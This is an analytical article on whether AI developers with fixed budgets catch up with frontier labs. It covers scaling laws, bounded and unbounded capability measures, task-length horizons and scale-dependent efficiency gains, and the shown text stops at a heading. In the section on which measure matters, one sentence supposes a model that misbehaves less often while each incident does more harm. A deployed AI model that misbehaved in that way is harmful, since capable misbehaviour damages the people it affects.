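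The evidence is weak, however. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the research, describes the data as "suggestive, but still sparse". A low price can also reflect competition between sellers rather than cheaper computation. MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, and Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap on any such measure must eventually close as models improve. Convergence on MMLU-Pro can't show that the models are becoming equal in abilities that the test doesn't measure. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index in January 2026 and no longer actively reports it, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the leaderboard can't extend the comparison to current models.

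The evidence on training budgets is weaker still, and it doesn't clearly support the model. The paper has no estimates of training compute for the models in its data, so it uses the number of parameters as a rough substitute. That number is public only for open-weight models. It can also be a poor proxy for compute, because developers often train small models on far more data than the scaling law recommends, or train them on a stronger model's outputs (distillation).

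With those limitations, Gundlach and colleagues found the training data "inconclusive" and tentatively read the performance gap as constant or growing. They argue that this could still fit their model, because they date 7-billion-parameter models as state of the art around 2023, which would put the gap's peak around 2027. But the largest gap they observed was in 2023 and 2024, earlier than predicted. The paper's main claim about small developers therefore depends almost entirely on the formula, while its best data concern people who use models that others have trained.

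### The assumptions behind the result

The choice of loss as the measure matters most. The model applies to systems that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which requires a limited set of abilities. Gundlach and colleagues also convert loss into scores on MMLU, an older version of the knowledge test, by fitting an S-shaped curve. The gap in scores again opens and then closes, but the frontier lab's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need two or five correct answers in a row.

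Their other approach is to calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. For the $1,000 example, that is 13 tokens at the gap's peak, 30 after ten years and about 220 after twenty. These figures show the gap shrinking in more intuitive units, but they aren't independent evidence of convergence because they are calculated from the loss gap itself.

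With reinforcement learning and synthetic data, what a model learns may no longer be tied to human text at all. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so the model can learn skills that no human text demonstrates. Models generate synthetic data, which can be chosen to teach particular abilities. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result holds in these cases, because models would then differ in what they learn and not only in how well they learn it.

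This caveat has since become more important. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a curve fitted to text prediction can't explain the faster pace, though that pace doesn't show that small developers are falling behind.

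The paper also discusses competition as an exception. A tiny advantage may decide who wins a race or a game, and a player can look for situations that its opponent handles badly. A developer with exponentially growing compute might therefore keep pulling away from its rivals. Returns may diminish again once players approach perfect play, but many real contests have no such limit.

The model also assumes that efficiency gains are uniform, so that a $1,000 run benefits as much as a $1 billion run. Gundlach tested this at small scale in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Progress in the contest was consistent with a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year from algorithms, or about 2.2-fold with better data included. If the fixed-budget developer gained 2.2-fold a year while the frontier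 lab gained 2.8-fold, the peak gap would rise from 24% to 30%. At 1.6-fold, the gap would peak at 41% after 4.2 years. It would still close eventually, but small developers would be far behind for longer.

The assumption of steady spending growth can't hold for long. At 3.57-fold a year, the frontier lab that began with $1,000 would be spending about $114 trillion after 20 years, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Spending is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the top labs have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of AI compute partly because they use only some of it. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how many chips the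 world makes.

Slower growth in the frontier lab's training compute would help the fixed-budget developer. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the lab's training compute grew at that rate instead of 5-fold a year, the peak gap would be about 13%. Gundlach and colleagues simulate a lab whose growth slows or stops after five years and find that this makes little difference to the gap in loss. By the formula, stopping growth completely at year five lowers the gap at year ten from 10% to about 8% of the initial reducible loss.

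Finally, the model assumes that every developer can use the same techniques, although labs may keep their best methods and data secret. Fogelson and colleagues argue that convergence would still occur in the long run as long as some progress continues to reach everyone. The fixed-budget developer's reducible loss would still shrink towards zero, but this could take decades if little progress were shared.

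## How the measure of capability changes the answer

A fixed-budget developer catches up in loss because reducible loss can't fall below zero, so the frontier lab eventually runs out of room to improve. Some other measures of capability have no such limit. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson and colleagues find that the fixed-budget developer catches up on every measure with a limit and on almost none without one. Many abilities have at least one measure of each kind, so whether the developer catches up on an ability can depend on which measure is used.

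### The two theorems

Let P(C) be capability at effective compute C. P must be smooth and must never fall as compute grows, which is reasonable because a developer whose new model is worse can keep the old one. Both developers start with compute C0. Each year, efficiency gains multiply the fixed-budget developer's compute by a, while efficiency gains and extra spending together multiply the frontier lab's by a larger factor, b. After t years, the gap is

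P(b^t · C0) − P(a^t · C0)

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero for all values of C0 and all growth factors b > a > 1, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper limit is meek. P never falls and can't pass its limit, so it must approach a fixed level as compute grows. Both developers' compute grows forever, so both approach that level, and the lab's only advantage is getting close to it sooner.

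The second theorem covers measures without a limit. For these, the gap vanishes if and only if P(C) ÷ log log C goes to zero, meaning that P grows more slowly than log log C. The double logarithm appears because both developers' compute grows exponentially. After t years, the logarithms of their compute are t·log a + log C0 and t·log b + log C0. The difference between these logarithms increases every year, but their ratio approaches log b ÷ log a, which is 1.93 at the growth rates in the original meek-models paper. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure equal to log log C would leave a permanent gap of about 0.66 (the natural logarithm of 1.93).

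Log log C has no ceiling, but it grows very slowly. Raising it by 0.69 requires squaring the compute, so a developer at 10^24 FLOP would need 10^48 FLOP for the first such increase and 10^96 for the second.

The theorem also requires the slope of P against log log C to eventually move in only one direction. This rules out an ability that improves in equal jumps spaced further and further apart. Such an ability could grow more slowly than log log C on average, but the gap between the lab and the small developer would reopen each time the lab made a jump that the small developer hadn't yet made.

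The convexity test gave the effect of cheaper training when the larger budget stays a fixed multiple of the smaller one. Here that multiple keeps growing, which is worse for the small developer. The table compares the long-run results.

| Capability as a function of C | Lab's budget stays 100 times larger | Lab's budget grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure with a ceiling | Gap closes | Gap closes |
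| log log C | Gap closes | Gap settles at a constant |
| Square root of log C | Gap closes | Gap widens |
| log C | Gap stays the same | Gap widens steadily |
| Power law, such as C^0.45 | Gap widens | Gap widens ever faster |

Exponential growth in spending can't last, as the $114 trillion training run in the last section shows. Fogelson and colleagues partly address this by proving that the same measures are meek if the two developers' compute grows only as different powers of time, though convergence then takes longer. If the lab's spending stopped growing, the middle column would apply.

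### Accuracy and the number of nines

Test accuracy has a ceiling of 100%, so it is meek. To see how it depends on compute, suppose that a model answers a question correctly only if it gets T tokens right in a row. Ignoring the irreducible part of the loss, the probability of getting one token right is e^(−L), where L is the reducible loss. The probability of getting all of them right is

Accuracy = e^(−L·T) = exp(−T · A · C^(−α))

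Plotted against log compute, this accuracy curve is S-shaped, convex up to about 37% and concave above that. Real test scores look roughly like this. Fogelson and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who fitted S-shaped curves to scores on two large collections of questions, BIG-Bench and MMLU.

When errors are rare, the error rate is approximately L × T. Halving the error rate therefore requires halving the reducible loss. Under the scaling law, this multiplies the compute needed by 2^(1/α), or about 87, which Fogelson and colleagues round to 90. Cutting errors tenfold, for example from 1% to 0.1%, takes nearly three million times the compute.

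Someone who needs a very reliable system might instead count the nines in its accuracy, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is the logarithm of 1 ÷ error rate, so by the same derivation it grows linearly with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling.

Suppose both developers start at 90% accuracy and their compute grows at the original paper's rates. After 11 years, the fixed-budget developer reaches 99% and the frontier lab about 99.9%. After 22 years, they reach about 99.9% and 99.999%. Between years 11 and 22, the accuracy gap shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.1, but the fixed-budget developer's model goes from making about nine times as many errors as the lab's to about 77 times as many.

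The S-shape has reasonable support, but the straight line for nines is mostly theory. It assumes that errors are independent and that a single wrong token ruins an answer, but a reasoning model may notice and correct a mistake. Many nines are also hard to measure because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes, mistakes in a test can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

### Errors per step and the length of a task

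A small improvement in reliability can make a much longer task possible. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one wrong with probability ε, it finishes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps, which is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step and 693 at 0.1%. Improvements in the error rate must eventually shrink because it can't fall below zero, but the length of task has no upper limit.

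METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It tests each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

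Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested how task length depends on training compute. They used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within each family differ greatly in compute but very little in training method. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a slope of about 0.454. Task length therefore follows a power law, C^0.454, where C is training compute, and doubling task length takes about 4.6 times the compute. This relationship is strongly convex in log compute, since each tenfold increase in compute multiplies task length by 2.8, taking it from one hour to nearly three and then to eight.

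This is much faster than the simple theory predicts. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, the exponent would be 0.155 and doubling task length would take 87 times the compute. METR also typically finds that a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, whereas the theory, which assumes independent steps, predicts a factor of about three. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for that model, a factor of nearly 11. Evidently the steps of real tasks differ in difficulty, and there are some tasks a model fails every time.

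The power law itself is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues had only two families of models and estimated many of the task lengths from other tests, and their line flattened at the top. Adjusting for models whose size and training data were out of balance removed part of the flattening. But a curve whose slope declines with compute still fitted slightly better than a straight line, explaining 97% of the variation instead of 95%.

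That small difference matters a great deal for the theorem. In the formula for the curve, the logarithm of task length approaches a finite limit as compute grows. If that formula held at every scale, task length would have a ceiling and would be meek. Nobody should extrapolate either the curve or the straight line that far. The theorems depend on what happens at unlimited compute, and no experiment can distinguish a power law that continues forever from one that bends beyond the data.

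### The Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, each with a ceiling, into a scale that has none. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives every model a capability and every test a difficulty and a slope:

Score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They didn't use compute in the fit, so any relationship between the fitted capabilities and compute is a finding.

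Within three families of Llama models, capability rose roughly in a straight line with log compute. On the scale Epoch AI now uses, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the average slope is roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a frontier lab that multiplied its spending by 3.5 every year would pull ahead of a fixed-budget developer by about five points a year for as long as it kept doing so.

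These lines are based on only 12 models from one company. In the original units, the slope for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute was 0.18 and 0.20 in the two older model families but 0.12 in the newest, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

The same paper finds that METR's task length grows exponentially with the index, which predicts 85% of the variation in log task length. Combined with the average slope of the index against log compute, this implies that task length grows as compute to the power of 0.62. The range of slopes gives exponents from 0.44 to 0.74. This range includes Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.454, though the two estimates share some models and METR data. The index's linear growth in log compute and task length's power-law growth in compute are therefore largely the same finding on two scales. The frontier lab's lead grows steadily when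 measured by the index and at an accelerating rate when measured by task length.

### What the 2026 results add

Task length and the index have both grown faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that the trends in log task length and in a set of mathematics tests are two to three times as steep for reasoning models. It finds no acceleration on another measure, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a February 2026 post, estimates that task length is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

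These are trends over time, so they don't show how capability changes with compute. A faster trend could come from faster growth in compute, better methods or a steeper curve. METR could partly separate these causes in one case, using Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause, and that it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. That points to rising training efficiency, at least on the easily checked tasks that the index favours. If only Anthropic has those gains, they widen its lead on any measure, at least for a while.

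METR's measure also has a practical ceiling. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated task length of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Task length may have no limit, but METR estimates it from a finite set of tasks. Once the best models solve nearly all of them, a smaller developer's model could appear to catch up when it hasn't.

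Another objection is that these tasks are too clean. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal company figures to estimate that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the index gives lengths 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar anyway.

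If the lengths of tasks that AI can do in real work, or do reliably, are a constant fraction of METR's, these objections don't affect the theorem, because a thirtieth of an exponentially growing gap still grows exponentially. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success. But Naam also finds that task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but if the slower growth continues, the exponent for real work is smaller than the one for tests.

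### Winning games and winning prizes

Games are the clearest example of one ability that can be measured in several ways. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x ÷ (x + y). An Elo rating, as used in chess, is a logarithm of this strength.

Several studies cited by Fogelson and colleagues find that Elo rises linearly with log training compute. Jones (2021) and Neumann and Gros (2022) found this in the board games Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, and Thompson and colleagues (2022) found it in the history of chess and Go programs. Strength is then a power law in compute. Plotted against log compute, strength curves upward, while the win rate against a fixed opponent is S-shaped.

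Suppose a human champion has a strength of 1, a small developer's program 1,000 and a large developer's program 4,000. The programs beat the champion 99.90% and 99.98% of the time, so anyone who only wants to beat humans can use either. But the large developer's program wins 80% of its games against the small developer's. If the large developer's compute advantage keeps growing, that figure approaches 100%, even as the two programs' win rates against the champion become indistinguishable.

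Perfect play and draws may both limit strength. Lewis (2026), in *General Capability and Capabilities Generally Have No Good Y-Axis*, notes that top chess programs draw so often from the normal starting position that their tournaments use deliberately unbalanced ones. The kind of compute also matters, because a measure can rise a lot with more training compute but only a little with more compute used to play. In Jones's experiments, Elo eventually levelled off as programs spent more computation on each move.

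Some rewards depend only on rank. If a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the frontier lab can win it every time, even when other developers' models score almost as well. The theorems don't cover this case, because the reward depends on both developers' capabilities and can jump when one overtakes the other.

In practice, the smaller developer can win by luck. Suppose the larger developer's model has a true accuracy of 99.5% and the smaller developer's has 99%. On a test of 200 questions, they make one and two errors on average, so the better model wins outright only about 60% of the time and ties about 20% of the time. On a test of 20,000 questions, it would almost certainly win. So as two models converge, the smaller developer's chance of winning rises if the amount of luck in the test stays fixed, but the larger developer's model will still usually win if the test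 is precise enough.

### How long a gap can widen first

On any meek measure where a gap opens, it has to grow before it can shrink, but the theorems don't show when this happens. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate how long it might take. In their example, both developers start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier lab's task length doubles every seven months, and the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The table uses their formulas and adds a row for tasks that take a month of work (167 hours).

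| Length of task | Largest gap in success rate | Years until the largest gap | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 points | 1.8 | Under 1 point |
| 1 hour | 34 points | 3.6 | 3 points |
| 4 hours | 47 points | 4.8 | 8 points |
| 1 month | 74 points | 8.6 | 67 points |

Every measure in the table has a ceiling, so every gap must eventually close. But on harder tasks, the gap grows larger and lasts longer. For month-long tasks, this eventual convergence is of little use to a small developer planning for the next decade. Over those ten years, the frontier lab's 50% task length rises from about six minutes to 14,000 hours (some seven working years), while the fixed-budget developer's reaches 67 hours.

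Fogelson and colleagues present these as stylized estimates rather than forecasts. The seven-month doubling time is already longer than recent measurements, and the frontier lab's later task lengths are far longer than any METR can test.

### Which measure matters

The theorems classify measures of ability, and the same ability can be measured in many ways. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same AI models. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between a frontier model and a cheap one, but the second will keep seeing a difference.

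Danger depends on the measure in the same way. If most harm comes once a model crosses some threshold of ability, small developers' models will eventually cross it too. But some harms may have no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that misbehaves less and less often, while each incident does more damage because the model is more capable. The expected harm can keep growing even though the rate of misbehaviour can't exceed 100%.

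A more basic problem, Lewis argues, is that AI has no scale on which equal differences mean equal amounts of capability. Without one, we can't say that a gap is widening. The spacing of the Capabilities Index comes from the S-shaped function its designers chose, and other functions could fit the scores just as well. Task length is measured in minutes, but treating it as proportional to capability gives an odd result. It rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so that one step would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined.

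This objection seems right about capability in general. Any mighty measure can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the models, which makes it meek. If only the order is meaningful, there is no fact about whether the gap in capability closes. The question has an answer only for quantities whose size matters in itself, such as errors made, hours of work saved or money earned.

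METR has started to measure AI capability in dollars, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent improves something more cheaply than human experts do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports the first results, from the NanoGPT speedrun, where six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Six models on one task are far too few to show how the horizon grows with training compute.

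## When savings are larger for larger training runs

The comparisons between developers have so far assumed that efficiency gains are the same for training runs of every size, but some methods save more on large runs, and a few may save more on small ones. If savings grow with the size of the run, a frontier lab benefits more from a published method than a small developer does, even if the lab keeps nothing secret.

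Researchers measure these savings by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase under the old method to match the new method's performance. This factor is the same at every scale if the efficiency gain is uniform, but when the gain depends on scale, a figure measured on small models may be badly wrong for large ones.

### What a larger exponent does

Suppose that a new method raises the exponent from α to α' instead of just shifting the scaling curve to the left. Under the old method, a developer with k times a rival's compute has k^(−α) times the rival's reducible loss. Under the new method, the ratio is k^(−α'). To get the same ratio with the old method, the richer developer would need m times the rival's compute, where m^(−α) = k^(−α'). Therefore

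m = k^(α'/α)

For example, if the exponent rises from 0.155 to 0.17, a 100-fold budget advantage has the same effect as a 156-fold advantage did under the old method.

The curves for the two methods cross at some amount of compute, P, where both reach the same loss. A run of size C with the new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of

(C/P)^(α'/α − 1)

The gain is 1 at P and keeps growing above it. Below P the new method is worse, so a small developer would sensibly keep the old one. That developer may not benefit from the new method, but it is no worse off in absolute terms.

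The gap in loss can still shrink, because above P the new method lowers both developers' losses. If R is the reducible loss at P, the gap between runs of size C and kC is

R · (C/P)^(−α) · (1 − k^(−α))

A larger exponent increases the last factor, which is the share of the smaller developer's loss that the extra compute removes. But once C is above P, a larger exponent also shrinks the loss from which that share comes. Differentiating with respect to α shows that a slightly larger exponent widens the gap only while

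ln(C/P) < ln k / (k^α − 1)

With k = 100 and α = 0.155, the right-hand side is 4.42, so the new method widens the gap in loss only if the smaller run uses less than about 83 times P. If the smaller run uses more than that, the method narrows the gap in loss, even though it increases the larger run's advantage in effective compute.

The gap widens at any budget above P when capability is measured on a scale that rises linearly with log effective compute, as the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly does. If capability depends only on loss, the gap on this scale is proportional to log k under the old method and to (α'/α) · log k under the new one, so a 10% larger exponent widens the gap by 10%.

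### From LSTMs to Transformers

The best-studied case is the replacement of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) by Transformers after 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer relates all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which shares several authors with the meek-models paper, compares the two to help explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

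They first took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Each swap raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The largest saving, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after each layer's computation to before it.

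The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes gives a combined saving of 3.55-fold, but reverting all four at once removed only a 1.33-fold saving. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T. Estimates of total progress that multiply separately measured gains are therefore likely to be too high.

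The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so using 100 times as much compute with Transformers lowers reducible loss by the same proportion as using about 600 times as much with LSTMs.

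The fitted curves, which cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, also illustrate the complication about absolute gaps. The next table shows the gap in loss, calculated from these curves, between two developers when one has 100 times the other's compute.

| Runs compared (FLOP) | Gap in loss with LSTMs | Gap in loss with Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 and 10^18 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 10^18 and 10^20 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
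| 10^22 and 10^24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

For training runs of the sizes that matter today, the Transformer probably narrowed the gap in loss between rich and poor developers, while the richer developer would now need a much larger budget to reach the same loss with the old method.

The second scale-dependent change in the study was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most additional compute for larger models and increasing data only as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that size and data should grow at about the same rate. In their fit, the part of the loss that comes from limited data falls as the amount of data to the power −0.28. Under the older rule, that part therefore falls only as C^(−0.076), about half as fast as reducible loss falls under the newer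 rule. By the study's formula, the two rules perform almost equally at 10^20 FLOP, but the newer one reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18-fold at 10^24.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the team attributes a 352-fold efficiency gain to the Transformer, 3.7-fold to the rebalancing and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the rebalancing, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, total progress might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement Moore's law would bring in a decade.

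The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The final experiments together took three days on eight older graphics chips, and the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude in compute. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

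The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the evidence, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. The team also ran no experiments on data, and it isn't clear how many developers followed the 2020 advice.

The study may also understate scale dependence by treating the Transformer improvements since 2017 as the same at every scale. It does so because the old and new versions had similar exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. If those exponents are exact, a 1.33-fold gain in small models would become a three- or fourfold gain at the size of Grok 4.

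### Progress depends on the reference method

When savings grow with scale, the measured pace of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains a larger model every year with the same modern method. The researchers calculate that its training efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary modern Transformer. Both measurements are correct, even though the lab has discovered nothing new.

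The 63% figure assumes a developer whose compute grows 4.1-fold a year. By the same relationship, a developer with a fixed budget, whose compute grows 1.4-fold a year only because hardware gets cheaper, would see growth of about 12%. The first developer appears to make much faster progress, even though both use the same method and measure it against the same reference.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) makes a similar comparison, with somewhat different figures from the study's current ones. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute followed the historical trend, but only 155-fold for a developer held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which a developer can make only once.

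This casts doubt on a central number in the meek-models paper, its algorithmic gain of 2.8-fold a year. That figure matches an estimate from historical models whose compute was growing quickly. If most of that gain came from larger runs, a developer with a fixed budget gets less than 2.8-fold a year. Its position, including how many years it stays behind, depends on how much less.

### Other methods that favour large runs

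The Transformer may be an unusual case, so it matters whether other improvements behave the same way. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main innovations in language models into two groups. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help a great deal at large scale but help little or even do harm at small scale.

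They put the Transformer in the compute-dependent group and estimated its gain at 20- to 50-fold, using results from the original Transformer paper. One earlier translation system needed 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to match a Transformer that used 3.3 × 10^18. A comparison like this measures the gain at only one scale, so it can't show that the gain grows with compute. Their evidence for that comes partly from a 2021 study of speech models, in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

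Their own experiments used small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. Three compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. One of them, FlashAttention, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so part of that gain may be a saving in time rather than in compute. The compute-dependent innovations made the smaller model worse but roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. The classification predicts this improvement with size, but it also predicts much larger gains than these innovations showed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by a member of the team, acknowledges that most of the classification rests on published results rather than on tests at several scales.

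Mixture-of-experts models provide stronger evidence. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters than a conventional "dense" model without using more computation per token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage over dense models grows as a power of compute. Their formula predicted a more than 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts on each token.

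To test the predicted saving, the researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This result supports the predicted size of the saving, but the evidence that the saving grows with larger training runs comes from smaller experiments, of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The mixture-of-experts model also needs more memory, which FLOP counts don't measure, because it has to store all 17.5 billion of its parameters.

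Researchers disagree about whether the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents as for dense networks, counting only the parameters that each token uses. In that theory, adding experts can mainly change the constants in the scaling law, so the gain would be roughly the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought argues that this is too low and cites another study that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. If the gain grows with compute, more than 88% of past progress was scale-dependent.

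### Optimizers, where gains may shrink

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the size of each parameter's change separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat the parameters of each layer as a matrix, and their inventors have often reported that they train models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains, which shrank with scale. They tested eleven optimizers and carefully tuned the settings of each, including AdamW's. The best matrix-based optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. From a curve fitted to 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

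If this pattern held generally, new methods would help small developers more than large ones, because the exponent would fall and a given budget advantage would be worth less. The effect would be modest. If a small developer's effective compute grew 1.4-fold while a larger rival's grew 1.1-fold, a 100-fold gap between them would shrink to about 79-fold.

Later studies suggest that poor settings for the larger models at least partly caused the shrinking gains. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how to change the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and other settings as a model grows. With their rules, Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.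 They also explain that slightly bad tuning can hide the whole gain, because if the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 2% difference in loss is equivalent to a 40% difference in compute.

Other tests give a mixed picture:

- *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the original Muon got worse as models grew but that a variant of it held up. Two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, did best at 720 million parameters.
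- Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, introduced ADANA, an optimizer whose memory of past steps lengthens during training. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to match it, and the gain held or grew from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Muon's gain shrank in the same tests.
- *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) varied the amount of data per parameter instead. Muon and SOAP kept a roughly constant advantage over AdamW, while ADANA started behind them and caught up as training got longer.

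Researchers have not yet settled whether an optimizer can change the exponent itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found little difference in exponent between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler and older method. But *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) includes a small Transformer experiment in which the exponent was 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for SGD. The first paper used SGD settings recommended by an earlier study, including high momentum, so tuning may again explain the disagreement. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found exponents of 0.31 and 0.12 for two optimizers in a simplified mathematical model of learning, but left open whether the difference carries over to large language models.

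An analysis can also assume in advance whether savings change with scale. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) gives all optimizers the same exponents and fits only a scaling factor for each, because separate fits for each optimizer are unstable. This makes comparisons more reliable, but an analysis of this kind can't detect a gain that grows or shrinks as a power of compute.

### Better data

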